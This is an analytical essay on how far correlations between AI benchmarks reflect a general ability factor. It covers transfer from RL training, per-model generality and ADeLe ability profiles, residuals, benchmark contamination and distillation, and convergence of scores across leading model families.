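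*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same base model with a different set-up. The model scored 43.4% on the Diamond subset of GPQA both before and after RL on maths. The 9-point gain in science after training on maths in Yang and colleagues' table may therefore be mostly due to answer format.

Format can also hide a model's skills. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on two sets of short programming problems. Its score rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on MBPP. A real change in coding skill should have moved both scores in the same direction. When they trained the base model on code, its maths score fell and its answers became inconsistent in form. A version that had already learned to follow instructions improved at maths after the same training.

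Yin and colleagues provide the best evidence that some transfer is real. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 maths problems and another on 5,000 chat requests. For the chat requests, a second model trained on human preferences scored each reply without seeing a correct answer. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with maths training and to 79.2% with chat training. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6% after maths training and 20.0% after chat training, while format errors made up only 1.8% of answers before training.

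Transfer from maths to chat was weaker. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies, the base model's win rate was 4%. Maths training raised it to 30% and chat training to 61%.

A model can't learn much mathematics from a few thousand chat requests, and 1,000 were enough for most of the gain. RL probably brought out skills the model already had from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. Cheng and colleagues propose this explanation for maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining data. On AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model without RL caught up with the RL-trained version when each had 64 tries per problem. On Zebra Puzzle, RL let the model solve problems that the version without it did not solve. With the 32-billion-parameter model, though, the RL-trained version stayed ahead on AIME as well.

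Of the four accounts, process overlap fits these results fairly well. If the base model had learned enough maths but did not work through problems carefully, practice on almost any subject could raise its maths score. Its logic score would rise less if it also lacked a skill specific to logic puzzles.

Nearly all the RL experiments with detailed results used small Qwen models, which may be unusual. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which random or deliberately wrong rewards made Qwen models better at maths but helped other model families much less. The leading companies also use far more RL than any of these experiments did. Epoch AI thinks RL at that scale may now improve models at everything at once, but considers the question open.

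### How much transfer a general factor needs

Partial transfer can still produce strong correlations. Suppose that developers decide how much to invest in each of two domains independently, and that work on one also gives the other a fraction t of the gain. The two scores will correlate at

r = 2t / (1 + t²)

To reach Epoch AI's median of 0.73, t has to be about 0.43. With ten domains that all help one another equally, a t of 0.30 is enough.

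In Yang and colleagues' results, training on data from other domains produced 71 to 94% of the maths gain that training on maths data did. The equivalent share was 33 to 68% for science, but only 5 to 17% for logic and puzzles. For maths and science, transfer this large could explain strong correlations between benchmarks, though the format effects probably inflate these shares. Transfer to logic and puzzles is too small to do so. If those scores also correlate strongly with all the others, developers are probably training on logic and puzzles too, or something else, such as model size, is raising all the scores.

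### People and models as test-takers

The average correlation of 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's data is well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people. More reliable tests could explain some of the gap, because measurement error lowers correlations, so models' abilities aren't necessarily more unified than people's. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The tests in the study had a median reliability of 0.97, while Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of subtests in a standard adult intelligence scale at 0.75 to 0.80 in practice.

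Their tests were also almost all verbal, and people's scores on verbal subtests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. If those subtests have a reliability of 0.80, Spearman's correction for noise raises the correlations to between 0.69 and 0.75. The two differences together could therefore explain the whole gap, but verbal subtests may be more reliable than 0.80, which would leave some of it unexplained.

Other differences between models and people affect what the correlations mean. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping internet text, so their scores may correlate because of shared data rather than a shared mechanism. Unlike human test takers, models are also designed by developers who want to raise scores on benchmarks they know about.

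### Achievement and intelligence

If developers prepare models for the tests, high scores may show achievement, meaning what a model has learned to do, more than intelligence. Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued in 2024 that the evidence for current AI systems favours achievement, because a test of intelligence has to use novel tasks. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" to avoid deciding between achievement and intelligence, though Krakauer attributes Gignac and Szodorai's conclusion to them.

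In 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Because IBM had built Watson for that game, the psychologist Douglas Detterman responded that year with a challenge in which computers would take a new set of IQ tests written by experts. At the easier level, programmers could add data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the harder level, the computer would have to rely on what it already had, and Detterman would count only success at this level as intelligence.

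Ilić and Gignac suggest that language models may partly meet the harder standard, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks themselves. But they also point out that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations, and make mistakes that people of modest ability avoid. Their data can't settle the matter, because two of their three tests of fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) were school-level maths, and the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96, was for a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics, which people learn in class.

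The transfer experiments can separate the two more directly, because they show how much a score depends on practice with the same kind of task. Yang and colleagues' model went from 21% to 98% on knights-and-knaves puzzles after training on 5,000 of them, but only to 30% after training on maths, so most of the 98% is achievement. The maths gain that Yin and colleagues got from training on chat requests is harder to classify, because the RL included little or no maths but the pretraining probably included a great deal.

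## A general factor across models does not make any one model general

Even if a single ability produced the correlations between benchmarks, every model could still be far better at some tasks than at others. A general factor describes how models differ from one another. To find out whether a model's skills are uneven, testers have to compare its own results across different tasks.

### Two invented populations

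Suppose that three models take a maths test and a charts test, and that people find the two tests equally hard. The table gives their scores, followed by those of three other models:

| Population | Maths | Charts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Even | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| | 50.5 | 50.5 | 0 |

In the lopsided population, the two tests correlate at exactly 1 and one component explains all the variance, yet every model scores more than twice as high on maths as on charts. In the even population, the correlation is −1, although no model's two scores differ by more than a point.

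This happens because the correlation formula centres each column, which means subtracting the column's average from every score. The lopsided population averages 60 in maths and 20 on charts, so its centred scores are (−20, −10), (0, 0) and (20, 10). The middle model now looks equally good at both subjects. For any model,

gap in scores = gap between column averages + gap between centred scores

The gaps between the three lopsided models' two scores are 40 − 10, 40 + 0 and 40 + 10. Centring removes the 40 points they share, which is the unevenness a user would notice. Standardising then removes the remaining differences of 10, because it turns the scores into (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The same steps turn the even population's scores into (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0), which look like those of two opposite specialists and a generalist.

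Unevenness that differs from model to model can lower the correlation and show up in residuals or smaller factors. It does neither in the lopsided population, because the gap there grows in step with the scores. A weakness that every model shares equally never shows up in the correlation, the residuals or the smaller factors.

### Differences between people and processes within a person

Psychologists have long debated a broader version of this problem. It concerns latent variables, which are quantities, such as g, that researchers infer from test scores because they can't observe them directly. In *The theoretical status of latent variables* (2003), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden accept that a latent variable can cause test scores. But in models of differences between people, they argue, this means only that differences in the variable cause differences in the scores. Such a model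 doesn't describe what happens inside any one person. To draw conclusions about that, researchers have to model the individual's own processes.

Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within each subject. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?*, crediting this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. Researchers can test directly for causes within a single AI model by training it further and measuring it again, as in the experiments on maths training.

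In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), Peter Molenaar used the ergodic theorems from mathematics to make a related argument, that findings about differences between people carry over to changes within one person only if everyone follows the same statistical process and that process stays the same over time. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, conclude that this is rare. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have lower resting heart rates than people who don't, but each person's heart rate rises during exercise. Molenaar's argument concerns change over time, but the arithmetic of the two populations is enough to show that correlations can't measure how even a model's skills are at one moment.

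### A generality score for one model

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) use task difficulty to measure how even a model's abilities are. In their view, a fully general agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. They object to measuring evenness by how much a model's scores vary from test to test, because 75% on one test is rarely equivalent to 75% on another and the result depends on how the tester groups questions into subjects.

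Their method starts with a curve, ψ(h), the share of items of difficulty h that the agent gets right. Then

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Capability is the area under the curve. Spread is zero if the agent solves every item up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it, and it grows as the agent fails more easy items and solves more hard ones.

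To apply this to the invented models, suppose both tests have items spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10, and a model that scores 60 solves every item up to difficulty 6 and none above it.

| Scores | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 60, 20 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 80, 30 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 50, 51 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 51, 50 | 5.05 | 0.05 | 20 |
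| 50.5, 50.5 | 5.05 | 0 | Unlimited |

Here spread is half the gap between the model's limits in the two subjects. Spread can be computed without subject labels, and adding or removing other models doesn't change it as long as the difficulty scale doesn't come from their results.

The spread can't distinguish specialisation from noise. A model that solved every maths item and no chart item would have a spread of 5, because it would get half the items right at every difficulty. A model that got each item right at random half the time would have the same spread. Telling the two apart would require repeated attempts at the same items.

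Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, a classic intelligence test, and based difficulty on how much computation it takes to generate each series. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some hard series that fit their pattern and failed on simpler ones that did not.

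In another test, 496 people solved 23 mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance, but some individuals were still very general. This resembles the even population, but less closely than it seems, because factors always look weak when measured on single items. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a trait that explained 12.3% of the variance in each maze would explain about three quarters of the variance in the total score.

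Measured generality also depends on how difficulty is defined. The researchers scored 419 programs that sort iris flowers into species, using two definitions of a flower's difficulty. The first was how many of the ten most similar flowers belong to a different species, and the second was how many conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower. The most general program was a type of decision tree under the first definition and a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier, under the second. The correlation between generality and capability changed from −0.32 to 0.11.

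### How ADeLe builds an ability profile

A single difficulty scale gives one number for how even a model's performance is, but it doesn't show where the model is weak. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

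The procedure has four steps:

1. For each scale, researchers write a rubric that describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+, with three example questions per level.
2. GPT-4o rates every question on every scale.
3. The model under test answers the questions. For each level of a scale, testers keep only the questions that have no higher rating on any other scale, so that a failure on a level-3 logic question isn't due to level-5 chemistry.
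4. Testers fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level. Its ability is roughly the level at which it gets half the questions right.

Zhou and colleagues applied this method to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the selected natural science questions right, and its ability, estimated from a curve fitted to its success rates, was 4.3. If the 699 questions at level 5 each appeared 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

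The profiles were uneven in recognisable ways. Larger models scored higher on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better at quantitative and logical reasoning and at picking out relevant information. The reasoning-trained models also did better on questions about people's beliefs and intentions, though the battery has only about 300 of these.

Profiles can also explain why a model's benchmark scores differ so much. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, which are all presented as tests of reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were similar, at 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K question is rated 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while a typical OlymMATH Hard question is rated about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard but a lot of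 scientific knowledge. Part of the model's apparent unevenness therefore comes from benchmarks that have similar labels but very different demands.

### Predicting results on new questions

To test whether the ratings are informative, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest (a predictor that combines many decision trees) for each model. It estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, using only the question's ratings. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text. The table gives each predictor's AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing), averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

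| Predictor | New questions, known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings do no better than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on unfamiliar ones. Accuracy fell from 0.88 on known tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of very hard questions, which leaves too few failures by the strongest models to learn from.

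These results support the ratings more than they support the ability profiles, because the random forest doesn't use the profiles. The results also don't show that models have 18 separate abilities, since six of the scales were enough for similarly accurate predictions in the preprint.

### The case against population factors

The ADeLe Team argues in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* that factor analysis suits people better than AI models. It works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI models change every few months, and their benchmarks cover a narrower range. If nearly all the models of one generation have an ability, or nearly all lack it, the ability explains no variance and no factor appears for it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning, which may not have separated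 models well until developers began training some of them to reason at length. The team thinks these problems are why published studies disagree about how many factors there are.

Population methods are also sensitive to duplicates. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that if a tester added many copies of one odd specialist to a population, the ordinary models would look like the exceptions.

The team goes too far in arguing that it is inconsistent to say language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and are also jagged. In the lopsided population, one dimension explains every difference between the three models, yet all three are lopsided, so the number of factors does not measure how many things a model can do.

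The team makes a similar complaint about the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale depends on the models and benchmarks in the data. This matters less to someone who only wants to know which of two models is stronger, since that question is about differences between models.

### Human choices in the demand ratings

Rated scales depend on human judgement rather than on other AI models. Zhou and colleagues chose the 18 scales through discussion and call the list "not definitive". They treat two abilities as distinct if they can imagine many tasks that need a lot of one and little of the other, so a different group could reasonably draw up a different list.

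The ratings are fairly consistent. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 question-and-scale pairs, with three people rating each pair, and then met to settle large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. But the human raters had helped to create the method, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way. DeepSeek-V3 did nearly as well as GPT-4o, at 0.83, and its ratings gave similarly accurate predictions.

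GPT-4o was one of the 15 models tested and also helped to grade the answers. The researchers dropped about 12% of the questions because GPT-4o and a second grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not both reach the same clear verdict on GPT-4o's own answers. This may be one reason GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15.

The ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers check them against real results and keep the ones that predict well. This is a good defence of the scales as a forecasting tool but a weaker defence of the profiles, because a forecast can be accurate even if level 4 on one scale is much harder than level 4 on another. The random forest would learn the difference, but a chart of the model's abilities would make them look more even or less even than they are.

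Zhou and colleagues try to make the levels comparable by tying them to people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should answer a level-2 question correctly, one in 100 a level-3 question, and so on. The scales therefore depend on the human population but not on other AI models. The researchers leave proper calibration to future work. For the hardest questions, at level 5, only about one person in 10,000 should succeed, so testers would need tens of thousands of people to see even a few correct answers.

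## What departures from the general factor reveal

ADeLe can describe a model's strengths only after someone has rated every question. An easier way to look for them is to compare the model's existing scores with what its general capability predicts. The differences, called residuals, show where a model is unusual relative to other models, but they don't explain why.

### How to compute a residual

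Suppose that the logistic curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index predicts 73% for a model on some benchmark, and the model scores 86%. The gap is 13 percentage points. In log-odds, also called the logit scale, it is

residual = ln(0.86 / 0.14) − ln(0.73 / 0.27) = 1.815 − 0.995 = 0.82

A residual of 0.82 would raise a predicted 50% to 69%, but a predicted 95% only to 98%.

Whether 0.82 is large depends on how far models usually stray from their predicted scores on that benchmark. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, gives a rough figure. It fitted one capability scale to 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks, and the gaps between actual and predicted scores had a standard deviation of 0.449. A gap of 0.82 is 1.8 times that. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about one in 15 is at least this large in either direction, so a model with 30 scores will typically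 have two of them by chance alone.

Zhu had to assume the same spread for every benchmark, because some had too few scores for a separate estimate. A residual of 0.82 would be remarkable on a benchmark with a spread of 0.3 but ordinary on one with a spread of 0.8. Short tests have a wide spread through chance alone. A score of 86% on 30 questions, for example, has a standard error of about 0.53 in log-odds.

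The prediction should also leave out the score under examination. If a model has four equally weighted scores, including the unusual one in the capability estimate pulls the prediction towards that score and shrinks a residual of 0.82 to about 0.62.

### One residual, several possible causes

Suppose the 86% was on a coding test. The developer may have put extra work into coding. The model may have been trained on the test questions, on tasks made to resemble them, or on a stronger model's coding answers. Or the score may just be luck. The residual is 0.82 in every case, so only other results can distinguish these explanations.

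| Cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Specialisation | Above prediction on other tests of the same skill, including new ones |
| Contamination or test preparation | Above prediction on a familiar test, but less so on newly written questions of the same kind |
| Distillation | Above prediction on the kinds of task in the teacher's outputs, below it on factual recall or unfamiliar tasks |

### "Claudiness"

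If a developer specialises, its models should score higher than the general factor predicts on several related tests, and this can show up as a smaller factor. In 2025, Burnham looked for such factors in the scores behind Epoch AI's capability index. He included benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the best result where a model had several reasoning settings.

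Many cells were still empty. Burnham converted the scores to log-odds and filled each gap from the five models with the most similar known scores, giving the closest ones the most weight. This method is called k-nearest-neighbours imputation. A principal component analysis of the completed table then found a first component that explained about half the variance. These are the largest weights in the second:

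| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard maths | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

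A high score on the component indicates strength in agent tasks relative to vision and, to a lesser extent, maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. Burnham therefore called the component "Claudiness", and thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose, by concentrating on coding agents. GPT-5's low score means that it is worse at agent tasks than its general level would suggest, not that it is bad at them.

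The statistical evidence for Claudiness is weak. In Burnham's parallel analysis, the second component was only borderline significant, and imputation may have strengthened it. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours are mostly other Claude models, imputation fills in its missing scores from theirs and so reproduces the family's profile. But BenchPress's second factor, from a newer table, shows a similar contrast, so the pattern is less likely to be pure noise.

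### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can also score higher than predicted because it had more training for that particular test. One way to check is to give every model the same training for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, using 61 open models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in all, and tested each copy on questions it had not been trained on.

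Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After all the models had received equal preparation, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone. The share that the general factor left unexplained therefore fell by more than half in both cases.

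The training might have created this agreement instead of uncovering it. To check, the researchers measured how well the models, before this training, predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after their release. For base models, this ranking agreed with the benchmark rankings after training at an average τ of 0.78, so the order largely existed before the training. For models already tuned to follow instructions, the figure was only 0.51. Some of the increase in agreement may also come from reduced noise, because small models that guess on a multiple-choice test end up in random order, and training can lift them above guessing.

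Giving models the same training before a test removes the effects of real specialisation as well as those of training for the test. If one developer has spent months on a skill and another hasn't, training both models on that skill narrows a difference that users would have noticed. The method therefore measures what a model could do after fine-tuning, which suits someone who plans to fine-tune it but not someone who will use it as it is. Outsiders also can't easily apply the method to commercial models, because some companies restrict fine-tuning.

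The choice of practice material also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection the examples came from. Their alternative needs no separate training set. The model first practises on a single solved question to learn the form of the task, then on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. The second stage rewards whichever answer the model gives most often.

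Before this preparation, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the average lead almost vanished. The starting scores came from the developers' own papers, so differences in testing may explain part of the original gap, but Wang and Heckel saw a similar pattern with Llama models.

Equal preparation might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, models benchmarks as a game between developers. It proves that under current rules the game has no stable outcome, because some developer can always gain by changing strategy. If testers tune every model before testing it, the game has exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and that outcome ranks the models by their underlying quality.

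### Fresh copies of old tests

Contamination can produce very large residuals. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes deliberately training GPT-2, a 2019 model, on public test data. GPT-2 then scored 97.7% on a set of factual questions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best ordinary model in the comparison, scored 50.2%. Most real cases are much less obvious, and the usual way to find them is to write new questions that resemble the old ones.

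Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new version of GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new questions, and it tended to fall further for models more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text. Differences in that likelihood accounted for only 36% of the variation in the size of the drop, so memorised text was probably not the whole cause.

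*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewriting by using a language model to turn each problem into a small program that generates new versions, with different numbers, names or wording, and calculates their answers. Across 16 leading models from 2025, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME maths competition fell from 84.5% on the original problems to 70.3% on the new versions, and every model scored lower. The drop was half as large on the 2025 competition, which had been in circulation for less time.

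To check whether the new versions were simply harder, the researchers ran the same procedure on two other benchmarks. Scores barely changed on GSM8K, which is widely known but easy, or on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less widely used. Familiarity is therefore the most likely explanation for the AIME results, although each year's competition has only 30 problems.

The average drop on AIME 2024 was 0.83 in log-odds, nearly equal to the residual in the worked example. But because all 16 models dropped, most of the drop would not appear in any model's residual. Instead, AIME 2024 would look easier on a capability scale than it is, and the residuals would reflect only the differences in how much familiarity helped each model.

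### Models that recite the test

The most direct evidence of contamination is a model writing out benchmark questions that were not in its prompt. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), four base models answered a benchmark question and then kept writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same benchmark, with their answers. By a strict matching rule, it recited 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K.

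The researchers then recalculated the scores with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0% to 76.5%.

ERNIE's recitation of test questions shows that it had seen them, but not how much this raised its scores. Its score on the fifth of GSM8K that it did not recite works out at about 87%, compared with 91% on the whole test. On OpenBookQA the figures are 97% and 99%. Either ERNIE could have answered most of the recited questions anyway, or it had also learned the others without reciting them. Marking all the recited questions wrong therefore probably overstates how much ERNIE gained from having seen them.

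Agents can also reveal their knowledge of a benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks their work with hidden tests, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* counts how often an agent states a rule that appears only in those tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, on 1. An automatic judge made these counts, and a capable agent could guess some of the rules, but the increase is hard to explain by guessing alone.

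On 89 software tasks with small changes to the requirements or starting code, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. This comparison had no control like GSM8K in the AIME study, so the changed tasks may just be harder. Developers have begun to retire affected tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives growing contamination as a reason to move to another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

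### The same ranking with different distances

If contamination distorts some benchmarks, it may also distort a capability index built on them. Zhu needed such an index to measure how fast the price of AI falls at a constant level of capability. Ten benchmarks link the older models on the index to the newer ones. Zhu tested whether models from different years with the same estimated capability did equally well on each of these benchmarks.

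On six of the nine benchmarks with enough data (MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, GPQA Diamond, HellaSwag and GSM8K), departures from the general factor differed between earlier and later models. Contamination would produce this pattern, since later models have had more chance to see the questions. But models from different years also differ in other ways, such as what their developers concentrated on. Comparing models from before and after each benchmark's publication would have been a better test. That was impossible for seven of the ten benchmarks because almost every model came after publication.

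Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. The two versions ranked 496 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models changed enough to affect the price estimates:

| How the analysis treats capability estimates | Yearly price fall, all ten linking benchmarks | Without the flagged six |
|---|---|---|
| As exact | 59% | 32% |
| As uncertain, by the method Zhu chose in advance | 40% | 29% |

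The fall in price depends on how much more buyers pay for a given step in capability. That amount changes when the distances between models change, even if their ranking stays the same. Removing the six benchmarks roughly halved the extra price associated with one standard deviation of capability when capability was treated as exact. With the method chosen in advance, the difference between the two price estimates was too uncertain to establish.

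The shift in distances shows that two scales can rank models in almost exactly the same order and still differ on how far apart the models are. Claims that AI progress has doubled in speed depend on such distances, so they may also change with the choice of scale. The shift isn't a measure of contamination, because removing any six of the ten linking benchmarks might have moved the distances.

### Where distilled models fall short

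There is little evidence on the skill profiles of distilled models. Most of it comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and from comparing a student with a few closely related models, not from residuals across a broad set of benchmarks. It suggests that students can learn a teacher's way of reasoning more easily than its knowledge.

The best-controlled experiment is by He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. They trained student models with 1 billion parameters to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities as well as the text itself. Moderate distillation tended to improve both reasoning and factual recall in students trained from scratch. In students that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, it still improved reasoning, but they recalled fewer facts than students trained on the text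 alone. Both comparisons used the same data mixture.

The researchers trace this to the teacher's confidence, which was high for maths and instructions but lower for general text. By the later stage, an ordinary student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most confident, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least confident. Most of the remaining facts were therefore ones on which the teacher gave poor guidance. The loss may not last, because after a final round of ordinary training the gap narrowed, and with larger teachers it sometimes reversed.

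Larger distilled models show a similar weakness. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-32B on three tests of stored knowledge. The distilled version consistently did worse than the reasoning version, and in several cases worse than versions with no reasoning training.

Common benchmarks could miss this kind of loss. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning a model on a specialist subject cut its score on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer, from 65% to 44%. Its score on MMLU, where it only has to recognise the answer among several options, held steady or rose slightly. The study used ordinary fine-tuning rather than distillation, but a distilled model with a normal MMLU residual could have the same problem.

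*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) gives a further reason to think that students learn mainly the form of the reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on incorrect worked solutions raised its accuracy on those problems from 13% to 35%, compared with 36% after fine-tuning on correct solutions.

The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is patchier. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports that distilled reasoning models did better on average than standard models on a simple logic problem, but that their results varied widely across versions of the problem with the same structure. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), distilled models did much worse than other reasoning models on FANToM, a test about what characters know and believe. FANToM gives credit only if a model answers every question of a given type correctly, so either occasional slips or a missing skill could explain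 the result.

Distillation can narrow a model less than it did in Huan and colleagues' maths-only experiment. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct kept most of its other abilities after training on a small number of solutions from a teacher model. One of the teachers, QwQ-32B-Preview, did far worse than its student at following instructions and at maths in other languages. In Wang and Heckel's experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept a consistent lead over its base model after both had the same preparation, which suggests that distillation taught it more than what the test looks like.

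## Whether model families are becoming more alike

Distillation, shared web data and shared benchmarks could all make models from different companies more similar, while specialisation would make them less so. Whether families such as Claude, GPT and Gemini are converging depends on what one compares. Two models can have the same overall score but different strengths, and even two that get the same score on every benchmark can fail different questions.

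### Overall scores

The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within three points of one another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to figures that Mantell and Stewart report in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. The table compares those scores with earlier ones for each company's main model at the time, taken from a data set that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

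| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, 144.7 | GPT-5, 150.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 146.7 | 5.3 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, 149.9 | GPT-5.2, 153.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.5 | 3.8 |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, 156.2 | GPT-5.5, 158.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 156.6 | 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 169 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | Gemini 4 Argon, 166 | 3 |

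This apparent convergence depends heavily on which company released a model last. In early September 2026, Google's newest model was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 157, nine points below Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Argon closed most of that gap in October, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, eight points above Argon. The scores are also imprecise. In May, Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro ran from 154 to 165. The three companies have stayed within a year's progress of one another, but there is no clear trend towards equality.

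Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Lags at release have gone up and down since 2024: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

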